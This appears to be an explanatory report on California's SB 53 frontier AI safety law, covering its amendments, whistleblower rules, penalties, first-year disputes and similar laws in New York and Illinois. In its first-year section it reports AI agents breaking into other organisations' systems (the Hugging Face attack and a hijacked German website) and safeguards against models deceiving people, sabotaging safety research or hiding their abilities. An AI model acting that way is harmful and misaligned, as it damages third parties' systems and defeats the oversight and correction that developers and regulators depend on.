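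No public sign of either, or of any lawsuit against SB 53, had emerged by December 2026. The closest case concerns another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block that law and lost. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state had urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, to uphold the decision. SB 53 also compels companies to disclose information, so a victory for xAI on appeal could encourage a similar challenge to SB 53.

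Congress could affect SB 53 more than a single lawsuit could. Two House members, one from each party, have drafted a bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If passed in that form, it would probably suspend SB 53's main duties. Californians would lose less protection the more closely the federal rules matched those duties.

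## The objection that the law was cut too far

Some of SB 53's early supporters thought it had been weakened considerably before it reached Newsom. They objected to changes Wiener made after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted on the bill in July 2025 and before its second hearing in September. The committee's staff listed these changes and wrote that their purpose was to "address opposition concerns".

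| Provision | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of large developers | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
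| Risk assessments for models used in-house | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The audits would have given the state a regular outside check on whether companies followed their own safety plans. Auditors would have had access to any material they reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results. But the audit requirement would have begun only in 2030, so removing it did not affect the law's first year.

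The change on stolen weights took effect immediately. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag". Both described a danger that exists before anyone gets hurt, when a report would be most useful.

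One late change made the law broader. Until 5 September, the bill set the threshold for a mass-casualty event at 100 people. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had questioned that number at a hearing, and the final law lowered it to 50.

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for particular edits. Two weeks after the amendments, Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall many of the details. His communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, one of the trade groups that wanted further amendments.

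The San Francisco Public Press also asked for legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from outside organisations, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. In the letters, opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. Gandhi of Encode said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblower provisions too. Industry pressure is therefore the best explanation for the changes to those provisions, although no public document links the wording to one company.

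### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that nobody knows how many people this includes. A court may have to decide whether the term covers anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

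Covered employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older California law that protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. SB 53 expressly preserves that law.

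| Action | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Using a large developer's anonymous internal channel | Guaranteed | Unclear | Not guaranteed |

Large developers must share reports made through the anonymous channel with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. If a company punishes a covered employee, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

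The financial deterrent is weaker. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue. Luskin (2025) complained in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. LawAI interprets the law as carrying over the Labor Code's existing remedies, so the gap may be smaller than Luskin feared.

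Two organisations that had supported early drafts criticised the final wording. Tracy Rosenberg, advocacy director of Oakland Privacy, said she had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections, but the final bill covered only certain people and certain threats. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, said the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation.

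Gandhi defended limiting who could use the whistleblower protections, saying that broader access might lead more people to use them unfairly against companies. He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the labs' worries about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes.

His argument about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but does not expressly protect disclosures to the press. It also exempts whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. A contractor who took a concern to the Attorney General would therefore put few secrets at risk. LawAI also notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Gandhi's worry about unfair complaints has more force, but the law already excludes baseless complaints by requiring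 reasonable cause.

### Two claims about harm and penalties

The text of SB 53 contradicts the Public Press's December 2025 report that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it lists require actual harm, but the list determines what companies must report and which employees have special protection. It does not limit what those employees can disclose.

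A safety researcher who finds that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon can go to the Attorney General before anybody is hurt. An employee who learns that the company has skipped a test it promised in its framework can do the same. Wiener was therefore closer to the truth when he told the Public Press that he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm.

Rosenberg objected that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but the employee still has to judge whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property. LawAI worries that this will discourage reports, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify unless the company had also broken a law. According to the Public Press,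 federal whistleblower rules for aviation, cars and railways cover any safety hazard and protect contractors.

The news organisation also claimed that the maximum penalty for a mass-casualty event is $20,000 per life, or $1 million divided by 50. But SB 53 sets no penalty for causing deaths. The California Legislature attached the fines to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a company's own framework. A company can be fined for several violations even if nobody is hurt. If it did everything it had promised, it would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model caused thousands of deaths. Bereaved families could still sue, because the act leaves existing legal remedies in place.

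### The first year

The first prominent accusation under the law came in February 2026, about a month after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

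OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with an ability to work independently for long periods, and said its tests and experts suggested that this model lacked that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Calvin wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

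The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework may help the company less than it hoped. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by clarifying the framework before the release, which the law allows.

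The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. But after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He filed the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance suit in November.

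OES had already decided that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover other incidents that came to light in 2026. AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the German incident, which shows what the public can miss when reporting is voluntary. An OES spokesperson said that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

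Undoing the late amendments would probably not have closed this gap. The earlier wording on stolen weights would not have helped, because public accounts of these incidents describe agents breaking into other systems rather than people stealing a developer's model. Wiener and Calvin pointed instead to SB 1047, which Wiener believed would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Calvin said it could have led to mandatory audits and stronger duties to prevent a loss of control.

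Without an audit requirement, OpenAI could set the terms of the outside investigation. It let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticized state laws for requiring companies to report incidents without saying what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that the European Union's rules were broader in this case, making the Hugging Face attack reportable, but might miss future incidents.

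Outsiders cannot be sure which companies SB 53 covers. The Public Press listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but in January 2026 LawAI said OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer. Coverage depends partly on how much computing power a company used, which it might not disclose.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, treated the law's scope and the level of detail in safety frameworks as choices that California still had to make. They called SB 53 a critical first step and urged the state to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so all three now have a stake in how the state applies the law.

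Others valued the law's limits, but even Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality unless OES analysed them and shared its findings. Any disclosure law carries this risk, and requiring more reports would not remove it.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. John Bailey compared all three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) and called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

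New York's RAISE Act changed considerably before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, had lobbied her to align it with SB 53. She proposed replacing the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from California's. The Public Press reported that the sponsors resisted and preserved stronger provisions on accountability and liability.

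The final deal was more mixed than that account suggests. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days. But it cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. The maximum for a first violation is the same as California's.

New York's whistleblowers also have an advantage under the state's general employment law, separate from the RAISE Act. That law already covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Whistleblowers do not have to show that a disaster could harm more than 50 people.

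Illinois went further on verification. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), the Illinois law dates to mid-2026 and is based on those of California and New York. The main difference, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), is that Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. The auditors must assess compliance and internal controls and describe any material departures from the law. Developers must publish a summary of the auditors' report, and state officials can see the full version.

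OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so by 2026 at least two leading developers could accept the kind of audit that California had dropped the year before. Wiener still may not have been able to keep the audits in 2025, when he needed Newsom's signature. He told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign".

### California's next steps

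Trade groups objected to mandatory audits on the grounds that AI auditing had no settled standards or professional rules. California's legislature responded in 2026 with two linked laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 provides for a commission to write minimum and more advanced safety standards, and for the state to recognise especially capable auditors as independent verification organisations.

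The bill's author described the SB 813 standards as voluntary, so the two laws create a system for auditing frontier models but do not require developers to use it. Another new California law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

Encode offered to support SB 813 if its author amended the bill to let the legislature appoint a meaningful share of the commission. Encode did not want one branch of government to have undue influence over safety standards. The author agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

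The commission on which Encode had won those seats may never meet. The July version of SB 813 would have given its work to a different body, the e-Safety Advisory Commission, if a separate bill created that body. WilmerHale's legal summary, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), confirms that Newsom signed that bill, AB 1709, on 10 September. The e-Safety Advisory Commission will therefore take over the work if the final text of SB 813 kept the clause.

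By then the politics had shifted. OpenAI, which had sought an exemption from SB 53 a year earlier, said in August that the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). ARI quotes an earlier remark by Newsom that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In September he issued an executive order telling agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The order also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and consider how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models.

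The recommendations came out on 18 November, and the Governor of California published a summary. They call for baseline state safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Companies would have to report more incidents and maintain verified shutdown plans, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

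SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The new recommendations would bind developers only if legislators enacted them, and until then SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies.
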